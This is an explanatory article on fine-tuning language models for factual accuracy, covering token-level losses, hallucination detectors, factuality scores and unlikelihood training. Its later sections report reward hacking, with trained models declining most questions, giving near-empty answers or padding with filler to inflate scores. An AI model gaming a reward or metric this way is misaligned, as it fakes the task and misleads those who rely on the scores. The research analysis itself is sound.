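# Token-level and contrastive fine-tuning for factual accuracy in language models

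## How fine-tuning works on tokens, and where false statements sit

Token-level and contrastive fine-tuning are two approaches to training a language model so that it writes fewer false statements. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. As *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) sets out, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of these single steps. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, that gives

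$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Nothing in the product refers to truth. A false sentence that resembles the training text can have a high probability, and a true but unusual one a low probability.

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text. They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on prompts paired with given answers; when the prompts are instructions, the usual name is instruction tuning. SFT adjusts the model's weights, written $\theta$, to make the given answers more probable. It does so by minimizing the cross-entropy loss:

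$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term in the loss corresponds to one token of the answer. It is zero when the model gives that token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. *PriFT* (2026) multiplies each term by a weight and notes that standard SFT sets every weight to 1. Standard SFT therefore gives a preposition the same weight as a date.

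Many experiments in this field use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and learns only a correction to it, $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices of rank $r$ and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### What cross-entropy does to a wrong year

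The sentence "Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics" is true. A false copy differs only in having "1905" instead of "1903". Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split a year into several tokens, but this example treats it as one to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a training answer contains the false statement that Marie Curie shared the 1905 Nobel Prize. Suppose also that after "Marie Curie shared the" the model gives "1903" a probability of 0.80 and "1905" a probability of 0.05, with the remaining 0.15 spread over thousands of other tokens. The loss at "1905" is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the model gives "Prize" a probability of 0.98 after "Nobel", the loss at "Prize" is only about 0.02.

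Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive how training changes the logits at a single position. The gradient raises the logit of the given token by one minus its probability and lowers every other logit by that token's own probability, so the changes sum to zero. Here the logit of "1905" rises by 0.95 and that of "1903" falls by 0.80. If one training step changed the logits by exactly these amounts, the probability of "1905" would rise from 5% to about 20%, and that of "1903" would fall from 80% to about 56%. Real training changes shared weights in much smaller steps, but it pushes in the same direction. The push on "Prize" is 0.02, nearly fifty times weaker than the push on the false year.

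Li, Chen and colleagues illustrate this drawback with the sentence "I like coffee", where training on "coffee" takes probability away from "tea", a good alternative. In the Curie sentence, the true token loses the most probability because the model had given it the most. The researchers also point out that cross-entropy keeps moving probability away from the alternatives until they have almost none. A model that sees the false copy often enough will therefore give "1903" almost no probability in this context.

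This is a side effect of something useful. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, observe that SFT corrects hardest at the tokens the model finds least likely, and that at such a token the model may be uncertain and the answer may contain new information, or the model may already favour a sound alternative and the answer may be wrong. The loss is the same in both cases. If the example is reversed, so that the model favours "1905" and the training answer has "1903", the same strong push corrects a real error.

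The model's own probabilities cannot settle which case it is either. One family of methods reweights the terms of the loss by confidence. *PriFT* describes one example, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. If the model gave the false "1905" a probability of 0.05, the token would have a twentieth of its usual influence, but so would a true "1903" to which the model wrongly gave the same probability. Li, He and colleagues add that such weights are never negative. They can shrink the push towards the demonstrated token, even to zero, but cannot reverse it. Deliberately lowering the probability of "1905" requires a different loss term and outside evidence that the token is false.

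### False of the world, or unsupported by the document

"False" can refer to two separate failures. A statement fails on factuality if it is untrue of the world, as the "1905" sentence is, regardless of what text the model was given. It fails on faithfulness if a document supplied with the prompt doesn't support it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the difference. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, without naming the year of the election. One model's summary referred to the "2016 London mayoral election". The year was right but didn't appear in the article, so the summary was factual but unfaithful at that word.

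The journalist's summary, which served as the training target, also contained "2016". SFT on such a target rewards the model for adding details the document does not support. Maynez and colleagues note more generally that training for likelihood does not necessarily reward faithfulness.

How often unsupported content is true depends on the models and the task. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 articles, and over 90% of the material from outside the article was wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the unsupported content in the summaries they studied was consistent with world knowledge. The largest count is from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of 17,790 responses that six models wrote from supplied passages, data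 or news articles. Annotators marked every stretch of text that the supplied material contradicted or did not support, and flagged 13.5% of those stretches as possibly true. One example was the name of a local officer whom the source never mentioned.

An answer can also be faithful to its source but false. If a supplied biography misprints the year of Curie's physics prize as 1905, a faithful answer repeats the error. A method that improves faithfulness may therefore not improve factuality, and it makes factuality worse when the document is wrong.

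Most recent writing uses "hallucination" for both failures. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, divides hallucination into a factuality type and a faithfulness type. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead reserves the word for output that is inconsistent with the prompt or the training data, and treats factuality as a separate problem. In its example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. The answer is false but consistent with the training data, so by this definition it is not a hallucination. The dispute is partly about words, but the distinction matters in practice because checking faithfulness requires only the document, whereas checking factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to find or itself open to dispute.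 That probably explains why so much of the data with errors marked word by word, including RAGTruth, concerns faithfulness.

### One wrong token in forty

Suppose the false Curie sentence is part of a 40-token answer in which every token except "1905" is correct. Training on the answer with SFT teaches the model to produce "1905", but removing the answer from the training set also discards the 39 correct tokens.

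Methods that learn from a verdict on the whole answer have a similar difficulty. In reinforcement learning the model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. With a single score per answer, every token in it gets the same treatment. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, write the relevant part of the update as

$$A\left(\sum_{t \in H} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_{t \in F} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

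where $A$ is the answer's score relative to other answers to the same prompt, $H$ is the set of hallucinated tokens and $F$ the set of sound factual ones. When $A$ is negative, the first sum lowers the probability of the false tokens, as intended. The second lowers the probability of true statements. The same penalty also falls on neutral words such as "the", which the formula leaves out. In the 40-token answer, one token deserves the penalty and 39 others share it.

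Averaging over many samples reduces this problem considerably. The words "Nobel Prize in Physics" appear in both good and bad answers, so the increases and decreases in their probability should partly cancel, and the remaining effect should mostly be on the year. But this takes a lot of samples, and it works badly for correct content that appears mainly in answers that also contain an error. Long, detailed answers are the obvious example, since they have more places to go wrong. In RAGTruth, the number of spans marked as hallucinated generally rises with the length of the response. A model trained this way can avoid the penalty by writing less.

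Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with one pass-or-fail reward per answer on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions with supplied evidence. The share of responses free of hallucination rose from 34.6% to 90.2%, but informativeness, measured against the original model's answers, was only 39.1%. The coarse reward probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because informativeness also fell, to 57.9%, with BALTO, their token-level alternative. Some of the lost content may be information the model could not state reliably in the first place.

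Real answers on FinLLM-Eval closely fit the picture of one bad token in forty. In a pilot study with the same model, Li, Guo and colleagues found that hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average, or about one token in 36, with a median of 1.87%. Yet when they sampled eight responses to each question, 94.7% of the groups had at least one response with a hallucination. Groups in which five or more of the eight responses contained a hallucination accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations. All of these figures concern faithfulness to the supplied evidence.

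Many answers can contain an error even when few tokens are wrong. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, converted RAGTruth's annotations into word-level labels and found that 5.6% of words were hallucinated. After a non-hallucinated word, the next word began a hallucination 0.6% of the time. Over 131 words, the average response length in the corpus, a 0.6% risk at every word would give a 55% chance of at least one error. The actual share of responses with an error was somewhat lower, at 43.1%, because errors cluster in the same responses.

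RAGTruth also shows that most hallucinations are longer than one token. Itkin, counting words as tokens, gives a median of 5 tokens for a hallucinated span, the unbroken run of words that carries the unsupported content. The mean is 9.4, and only 10.5% of spans are a single word. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, count in the models' own smaller tokens and get a median of six to eight, depending on the model. Once a hallucination has begun, the next word belongs to it 90.2% of the time. For example, a model that has written that Curie shared the 1905 prize may well add "for work on cathode rays", because that is what the 1905 prize was for, even though Philipp Lenard won it. Consistent with this, Snel and Oh found that the models' uncertainty separated the first token of a hallucinated span from sound tokens fairly well, but separated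 later tokens hardly better than chance.

The spans also tend to be wider than the errors inside them. In an example from Niu and colleagues, the source gives 24 to 30 weeks as the best time for ultrasound pictures, but the response gives 20 to 32. The annotators marked eleven words, although only the two numbers are wrong. Span boundaries are also partly a matter of judgment. Two annotators agreed on 91.8% of the responses but on only 78.8% of the spans.

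False tokens are not always rare. Itkin reports that 53% of the tokens are hallucinated in the English part of PsiloQA, another set of answers with marked spans. A penalty on the whole response would fall on hallucinated tokens about half the time in such answers, so the case for finer-grained training is much weaker. The argument from scale applies best to long, mostly sound answers that contain a wrong name, date or figure.

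Researchers have tried two kinds of remedy. The first labels individual tokens as correct, false or neutral and changes the loss or reward on each, which makes "1905" less likely without penalizing the tokens around it. The second, contrastive kind trains on the difference between a more accurate text and a less accurate one, in the simplest case the true Curie sentence and its false copy. Its most common form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. When the two answers differ in most of their words, however, DPO again has the problem of applying one judgment to many tokens.

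## Finding which words are false, for training and for scoring

Both remedies depend on knowing which words in a text are false. Human annotators can find them, as they did for RAGTruth, but the work is slow. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, report that annotating one response took about ten minutes, and two people annotated each one. Software therefore produces most of the labels in large training sets, but the methods do not all mark the same words. The table applies four of them to the sentence "Marie Curie shared the 1905 Nobel Prize in Physics", in which only the year is wrong.

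| Way of labelling | Words marked as false |
|---|---|
| Planting an error in a correct text | "1905" |
| Checking atomic claims | "1905" if the claims are small enough, otherwise up to the whole sentence |
| Judging sentence by sentence | all nine words |
| Averaging the marks of several reviews | "1905" strongly; perhaps "the", "Nobel" and "Prize" weakly |

### Planting errors in a correct text

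A developer who puts an error into a correct text knows where the error is. Mishra and colleagues used this idea to train FAVA, a model that finds and corrects factual errors. They took about 30,000 passages from Wikipedia and 5,000 question-and-answer pairs. They told ChatGPT to rewrite the Wikipedia passages as blog posts, news reports, speeches and other genres without adding new information. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted errors one type at a time, an average of 3.1 per Wikipedia passage, and tagged every phrase it removed or added. FAVA reads the faulty text with the tags and corrections removed, and learns to produce the tagged version.

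For the Curie sentence, the tags would record that "1905" replaced "1903". The label falls on one token, and the record also contains the true version, which contrastive training needs. Of FAVA's six types of planted error, only wrong entities and wrong relations can usually be fixed by changing a phrase. The other four (contradictory, invented, subjective and unverifiable statements) can fill a whole sentence.

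The main concern about planted errors is that they may not resemble real ones. Annotators rated 50 of the generated passages from 0 to 2 on two criteria, where 1 meant that at least half of the inserted errors met the criterion. The passages averaged 1.66 for following the definitions of the error types and 1.36 for being realistic and different from the examples in the prompt. Passages in which the model inserted all the errors at once averaged only 1.1 and 0.9. The mix of error types also differs from that in real answers. Wrong relations make up 19.9% of the planted errors but only 4.7% of those that annotators found in ChatGPT's answers, while wrong entities are far more common in real answers than in the planted data.

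FAVA's training still carried over to real text. Mishra and colleagues measured detection by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a detector's marks that are right) and recall (the share of real errors that it marks). FAVA's average F1 for identifying the type of error in each sentence was 47 to 48 out of 100 on answers by ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, compared with 24 to 28 for ChatGPT with retrieved documents. These figures measure factuality because the annotators checked the answers against the web.

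### From claims and sentences back to words

Planting errors cannot label text that a model has already written. One way to label such text is to split it into atomic claims, each containing a single piece of information, and check each claim against evidence. The Curie sentence might yield three claims: "Marie Curie shared a Nobel Prize", "The prize was in Physics" and "The prize dates from 1905". A checker with a good encyclopaedia would reject only the third.

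The next step is to map the verdict back to the words of the original sentence, but the rejected claim paraphrases that sentence rather than quoting it. Marking every word the claim shares with the sentence would mark "the", "1905" and "Prize". Removing the words that also appear in accepted claims would leave only "1905". But if the splitting step had returned the whole sentence as one claim, there would be no accepted claims to compare against, and all nine words would be marked.

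*TriQua* (2026) makes the units more regular. It represents a fact as a basic triple plus qualifiers, and counts the triple as one unit and each qualifier as another. The Curie sentence could become the triple "Marie Curie, shared, Nobel Prize in Physics" with the qualifier "year: 1905", so one of the two units is false. TriQua links marked errors to units by searching for matching strings, which is simple but presumably fails where the wording has changed. HalluEntity, a dataset of biographies written by GPT-3.5, links the verdict on each atomic fact to the names and other entities in the text. According to *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), HalluEntity has only 157 examples, all checked by hand.

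Judging whole sentences avoids the problem of finding the right words, at the price of coarser labels. Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH-v2*, trained a 7-billion-parameter annotator that reads a question, one sentence of the answer and a reference document. It works in three steps:

1. It decides whether the sentence contains a fact that can be checked. If not, the label is "no fact".
2. It extracts the relevant passages from the document.
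3. It compares the sentence with those passages and chooses "no hallucination", "contradictory" or "unverifiable".

If the document gives the year as 1903, the Curie sentence is contradictory, and all nine words get that label. If the document does not mention the year, the sentence is unverifiable, and so is the true version with "1903". The labels therefore measure faithfulness to the reference document. The annotator's predecessor, *ANAH* (2024), also includes a corrected version of each hallucinated sentence. Comparing the two versions word by word would narrow the label to "1905".

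Gu and colleagues used their annotator to enlarge its own training data. They first trained it on 12,188 sentences whose labels people had checked. It then labelled new answers several times each, a majority vote decided the type of hallucination, and the researchers trained the next annotator on the larger set. After two rounds they had 822,520 sentences, and accuracy on a held-out test set had risen from 84.9% to 89.6%, compared with 87.0% for GPT-4.

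### Detectors that mark tokens directly

A token detector skips the intermediate units and scores each token directly. LettuceDetect, for example, takes a source and a response together as input and classifies each token of the response as hallucinated or not. Other detectors use different signals, and *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) uses the attention maps of the model writing the text.

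Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, start from the idea that a faithful word should be predictable from the source. Their detector hides one token of the response at a time, searches the source for the best match to the gap, and marks the token as hallucinated if the match is weak. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, it found 82.7% of the hallucinated text, while LettuceDetect found 62.1%. However, only 40.9% of the text it marked was hallucinated, compared with 66.9% for LettuceDetect, and its F1 was lower (54.8 against 64.4).

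The Curie sentence would be a hard case for this design. With "1905" hidden, a source's "1903" fits the gap very well, so the detector may label the wrong year as faithful. In a manual check, the detector misclassified 32 of 41 words that contradicted their source, but only 12 of 71 words that the source gave no basis for.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenHD, a larger system for detecting errors in mathematical reasoning. GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each problem, and four "critic" models quoted the fragments of each solution that they judged wrong. Only 64% of the quoted fragments matched the solution exactly, because the critics often changed formulas or line breaks as they copied. Another model then looked up the original wording, in up to three rounds, which raised the match rate to 98%. Each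 token was labeled 1 if it overlapped a quoted fragment and 0 otherwise.

Each critic reviewed each solution several times, and the researchers averaged its marks into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose four reviews of the Curie sentence mark "1905", "the 1905 Nobel Prize", the same phrase again, and nothing at all. The average is 0.75 for "1905", 0.5 for "the", "Nobel" and "Prize", and 0 for the rest. If only scores above 0.5 count as false, only "1905" is labeled false. Averaging smooths out disagreement about where an error begins and ends, but it doesn't correct a mistake that every review makes. The critics also had no reference documents, so while a critic could redo a calculation, it would have to rely on memory for a fact like the year of Curie's prize.

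Min and colleagues combined the four critics with weights fitted to labels from stronger models. The best critic, OpenAI's o4-mini, received a weight of about 0.6. With the fitted weights, the combined labels had an F1 of 78.2 against the stronger models' labels, compared with 60.2 with equal weights.

Because few tokens are wrong, a detector can achieve a low training loss by marking almost nothing. TokenHD's loss counters this with weights. For a token with label $a$ and predicted score $s$, it is

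$$\ell = -\left[w_{+}\, a \log s + w_{-}\,(1-a)\log(1-s)\right],$$

where $w_{+}$ is the share of tokens in the response with low labels and $w_{-}$ the share with high labels. If 5% of the tokens have high labels, $w_{+}$ is 0.95 and $w_{-}$ is 0.05, so a token marked 1 counts nineteen times as much as a token marked 0.

On faulty solutions to problems from Math-500, a standard test set, the smallest TokenHD detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached a token-level F1 of 63.6, up from 9.9 before training. QwQ-32B, one of the critics, scored 55.1, and o4-mini scored 71.4. Detector size had little effect on F1, with the 8-billion-parameter version reaching 64.6, but the larger detector marked fewer tokens in error-free solutions. It left 98.7% of them unmarked, compared with 94.8% for the smallest.

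The 8-billion-parameter detector did worse on unfamiliar text. Its F1 fell to 41.4 on maths solutions written by Gemini-2.0-Flash and to 49.4 on programming problems from the CodeElo benchmark. Adding code to the training data raised the CodeElo figure to 73.6. Min and colleagues did not test statements about the world, such as the Curie sentence, so TokenHD's results are evidence about the labelling method more than about factuality.

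### Detectors repeat the error rates they were trained on

Huang and Lane tested this kind of transfer more widely. Their benchmark, SHAM-Bench, combines 6,461 responses with human-marked spans from six datasets that cover question answering, summarization, translation, biographies and descriptions of structured data. Hallucinated words make up 3% of the average summary in RAGTruth but 47% in an older summarization set, partly because the models and the annotation rules differ.

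They found that detectors tend to reproduce the hallucination rates of their training data, whatever text they are given. RAGTruth's training summaries contain few hallucinations, and a detector trained on RAGTruth marked too little text in datasets with more of them. In PsiloQA's training set, 96% of examples contain at least one hallucination, and a detector trained on it marked too much text where errors were rare. This detector's F1 was 0.56 on a question-answering set with many errors and 0.07 on RAGTruth's questions.

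| Detector | Mean F1 over six tasks | RAGTruth questions | Older summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on RAGTruth | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| LettuceDetect (also trained on RAGTruth) | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| FAVA | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| PsiloQA | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted, with reasoning | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The RAGTruth detector ranks first overall in large part because RAGTruth supplies about 41% of the benchmark. GPT-5-mini, which had no special training for detection, performed most evenly across tasks.

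Either bias would damage a model trained on the labels. If the detector marks too few words as false, the model is trained to imitate false words, and if it marks too many, the model learns to avoid true statements. Huang and Lane conclude that balancing the two classes is not enough, and that the training data should also resemble the text the detector will be used on. But if training makes a model more accurate, it makes fewer errors, and a detector fitted to its earlier answers will probably start to mark too many words as false.

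The human labels are also imperfect. GPT-5-mini's marks at least partly overlapped 74.9% of the human-marked spans. Huang and Lane asked GPT-5.4 to explain the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. No person checked that figure, so it is rough at best, but the better detectors may be somewhat more accurate than their F1 scores suggest.

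### What the common scores take in and return

The same tools that produce labels also measure whether training has worked. The most common scores differ in what they compare a response with.

| Score | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | a biography and passages from Wikipedia | the share of atomic facts that the passages support |
| VeriScore | a response on any topic and web search results | counts of supported and unsupported claims |
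| MiniCheck | a document and a sentence | a verdict: supported or not |
| AlignScore | a document and a sentence | a number for how well the document supports the sentence |
| LLM judge | usually a question, a response and a reference answer | a grade, such as correct, incorrect or not attempted |

MiniCheck and AlignScore measure faithfulness to whatever document they receive. They can fail on unfamiliar material. In Huang and Lane's tests, AlignScore's sentence-level F1 dropped from 0.70 on summaries to 0.29 on responses based on structured data records. FActScore and VeriScore come closer to measuring factuality because they look up evidence about the world. However, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it.

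The choice of evidence and judge can therefore change a score by more than the effect being measured. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points in long responses, and the ranking of the models changed. Replacing one LLM judge with another changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for common misconceptions. For this reason, scores from different papers are rarely comparable, even when they have the same name.

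### How saying less raises the share of correct claims

FActScore and similar scores report factual precision. If a response contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, its precision is $P = S/T$. Nothing in the formula counts what the response leaves out. To include that, many researchers add a recall term with a fixed target of $K$ supported claims, and combine the two:

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}.$$

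In the following invented example, a model writes a life of Marie Curie before training and after two different kinds of training.

| Response | Claims | True claims | Precision | Recall, $K=20$ | $F_1@20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 14 | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |
| After training to say less | 6 | 5 | 83% | 25% | 0.38 |
| After correcting three errors | 20 | 17 | 85% | 85% | 0.85 |

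The last two responses have almost the same precision, although the shorter one has lost nine true claims. Their $F_1@20$ scores clearly differ. But with $K$ set to 5, all three responses have full recall, and the short one scores 0.91, above the original's 0.82. The result depends on how many true claims a reader wants, which no formula can determine. Many researchers set $K$ to the median number of claims in the responses they are comparing, so a model's score can change when the models it is compared with change. Amatya and colleagues found that this alone could change $F_1@K$ by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

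*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that recall is hard to define because, for most questions, nobody can list every claim an ideal answer should contain. It is easier to define when the prompt supplies the claims to include, as in the task this paper studies. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects $K$ as a poor estimate and reports precision alongside the number of supported claims. *FactCorrector* (2026) adds a measure of comprehensiveness, the share of relevant facts a response covers.

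Omissions and errors also need not cost the same. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark that checks each response against a list of expected content and penalizes a contradiction more than a gap. If $M$ items are present, $P$ partly present, $S$ missing and $C$ contradicted, the score for a group of items is

$$s = \frac{M + \lambda P + \mu C}{M + P + S + |\mu|\, C},$$

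with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and $\mu$ negative. Taking $\mu = -1$ for illustration, a response that covers five items of ten and omits the rest scores 0.5. One that covers five and gets the other five wrong scores 0. GAMUT also gives more weight to the items that matter most to the answer, and *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) likewise proposes weighting claims by importance. Under such a scheme, a life of Curie that omits her Nobel Prizes would lose more than one that omits her birthday.

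Some researchers deal with length during training instead. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) pairs a more accurate response with a less accurate one only if their lengths differ by less than 10%, so that the model can't just learn to prefer shorter responses. For the same purpose, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that combines VeriScore with terms for detail and relevance.

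### How far models can exploit the scores

Amatya and colleagues show that a model's score can easily improve without its answers getting better. They rebuilt five training methods for factuality, none of which fully reproduced its published results. They then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no substantial gain over the original model. Their training runs were shorter than the originals, and they ran each method only once, so the methods may work better than these results suggest. Even so, the cases where scores didn't match the quality of the answers are informative.

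The clearest case is KnowRL, whose score leaves out questions that the model declines to answer. On 500 short factual questions, the released KnowRL model raised this score from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published gain. But it declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, and the score rose only because the model attempted fewer questions, 35 in total.

KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns an average of $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ points by answering, so declining scores higher whenever $p$ is below two thirds. In most of the team's own KnowRL training runs, the model ended up declining almost every question, but this did not happen in the run that followed the method as published.

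FAITH's weakness was that it gave very short answers. After training on short answers, the model wrote biographies averaging three words, down from 274. It had the highest precision of any model on biographies, but only 0.4 supported claims per response and by far the lowest $F_1@K$. On a second set of prompts, its precision was 10% when responses without claims counted as zero and 78% when the researchers left them out.

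Rewarding detail encourages padding instead. The third method, FactGRPO, uses the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, whose main term, for factuality, is $S/(1+T)$. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. Nearly everything it wrote was true, and the factuality term gave it 0.93. A separate relevance term gave it 0, but that term could add at most 0.1, so it had little effect on the result. VeriScore also counted near-duplicate claims separately. For example, it treated the claims that a woman was "an activist" and "a community leader" as distinct, and counted the second twice.

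Such filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. It was at least as common in the other models' long answers, where the share reached about 46%. The run therefore shows that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training taught the model to produce it. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions. Those figures are upper limits, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

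The claim counts show a real improvement for a fourth method, FactAlign. On 190 prompts, its released model made about as many claims per response as its base model (45 against 46), but supported claims rose by 6% and unsupported claims fell by 19%. Precision alone would not have distinguished this result from that of a model that had only become terser.

### When one checker makes the labels and grades the result

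Every automatic checker misses some kinds of errors, and training on its labels pushes a model towards those errors. Suppose a model's answers contain 100 false claims and the checker recognizes 80 of them. Training that removes those 80 leaves 20. If the same checker grades the result, it reports no errors, whereas a perfect checker would report 20. The gap can grow, since the training doesn't discourage new errors of the kind the checker misses.

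*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured such a gap on medical and scientific questions, where a verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the score from a separate panel of judges improved much less and then levelled off. GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts before training. A stronger verifier, with 92% agreement, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The criteria covered more than factual accuracy, but the mechanism should be the same for a factuality checker.

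Using different models for labelling and grading helps if they make different mistakes. Min and colleagues labelled TokenHD's test data with GPT-5 and o3, and used neither as a critic. But two of the four critics also came from OpenAI, and models from one developer may well make the same mistakes. Human labels can have the same problem. GPT-4 drafted the annotations in the original ANAH data, and Gu and colleagues report that reviewers tended to leave the drafts unchanged. So GPT-4 matched the wording of the reference annotations better than ANAH-v2 did, even though it was less accurate about the type of hallucination.

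A checker can also be good enough for scoring and still produce poor training labels. Amatya and colleagues had two people judge 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Measured precision is therefore probably somewhat too low, which does little harm if it affects every model equally. The problem is more serious in training, because a developer who marked the words of every rejected claim as false would, at that rate, penalize supported statements about a third of the time.

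## Lowering the probability of words marked false

The most direct way to use a label marking a token such as "1905" as false is to add a loss term that makes the token less likely in that position. Two common terms are gradient ascent and unlikelihood loss. Both apply only to the marked tokens, but they differ greatly in strength, which probably explains why gradient ascent so easily wrecks a model.

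### How hard each penalty pushes

Let $p$ be the probability the model gives the marked token, and $p_k$ the probability of any other token $k$ in the same position. Gradient ascent takes the cross-entropy term $-\log p$ and reverses its sign, so that training lowers $\log p$ instead of raising it. Its changes to the logits are therefore those of SFT with the signs reversed:

$$\Delta z_{\text{marked}} = -(1-p), \qquad \Delta z_k = +p_k.$$

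Unlikelihood loss is $-\log(1-p)$. It is zero when the marked token has no probability and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $1/(1-p)$. The derivative of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ with respect to the token's own logit and $-p\,p_k$ with respect to another token's. Multiplying these and stepping downhill gives

$$\Delta z_{\text{marked}} = -\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = -p, \qquad \Delta z_k = +\frac{p\,p_k}{1-p}.$$

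Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, derive the same expression for a method that applies this loss to doubtful facts in training answers.

Unlikelihood changes each logit by $p/(1-p)$ times as much as gradient ascent does, where $p$ is the model's probability for the word marked false. So at a single position the two penalties move the logits in the same direction and differ only in strength. They are equally strong at $p = 0.5$, while unlikelihood is nine times stronger at $p = 0.9$ and 99 times weaker at $p = 0.01$.

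The table applies both to the Curie sentence and again assumes that one training step changes the logits by exactly these amounts. In the first two rows the model strongly favours the false year, and in the last two it almost never writes it. The remaining probability is spread over thousands of other tokens.

| "1905" before | Penalty | Change in its logit | "1905" after | "1903" before and after |
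|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Gradient ascent | −0.10 | 88.7% | 6% → 6.9% |
| 90% | Unlikelihood | −0.90 | 71.9% | 6% → 20.2% |
| 1% | Gradient ascent | −0.99 | 0.16% | 90% → 95.9% |
| 1% | Unlikelihood | −0.01 | 0.98% | 90% → 90.1% |

With gradient ascent, the gradient on a false token's logit is small when the model is confident in that token and large when the model would hardly ever write it. Since $\log p$ has no lower bound, the loss keeps falling as the token's probability $p$ approaches zero, and the gradient's magnitude approaches 1. Unlikelihood loss has a lower bound of zero, and its gradient on the logit shrinks to zero as $p$ does.

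The excess force matters because the logits all come from shared weights, so lowering one token's logit also changes the model's predictions on unrelated text. This problem recurs in research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular training data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B forget facts about invented authors, and the estimated damage to other text was about as large as the effect on the target. They attribute the damage to the factor $1/p$ in the gradient of $\log p$, which gives the most weight to tokens the model has already unlearned. Multiplying each token's term by a power of its probability reduced the damage considerably. *CALIBURN* (2026) uses a similar weight, which rises with the model's confidence in the unwanted token.

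Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced unlikelihood training in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to stop models repeating themselves, not to reduce false statements. It cut the share of repeated four-word sequences in one model's continuations from 44% to 6%.

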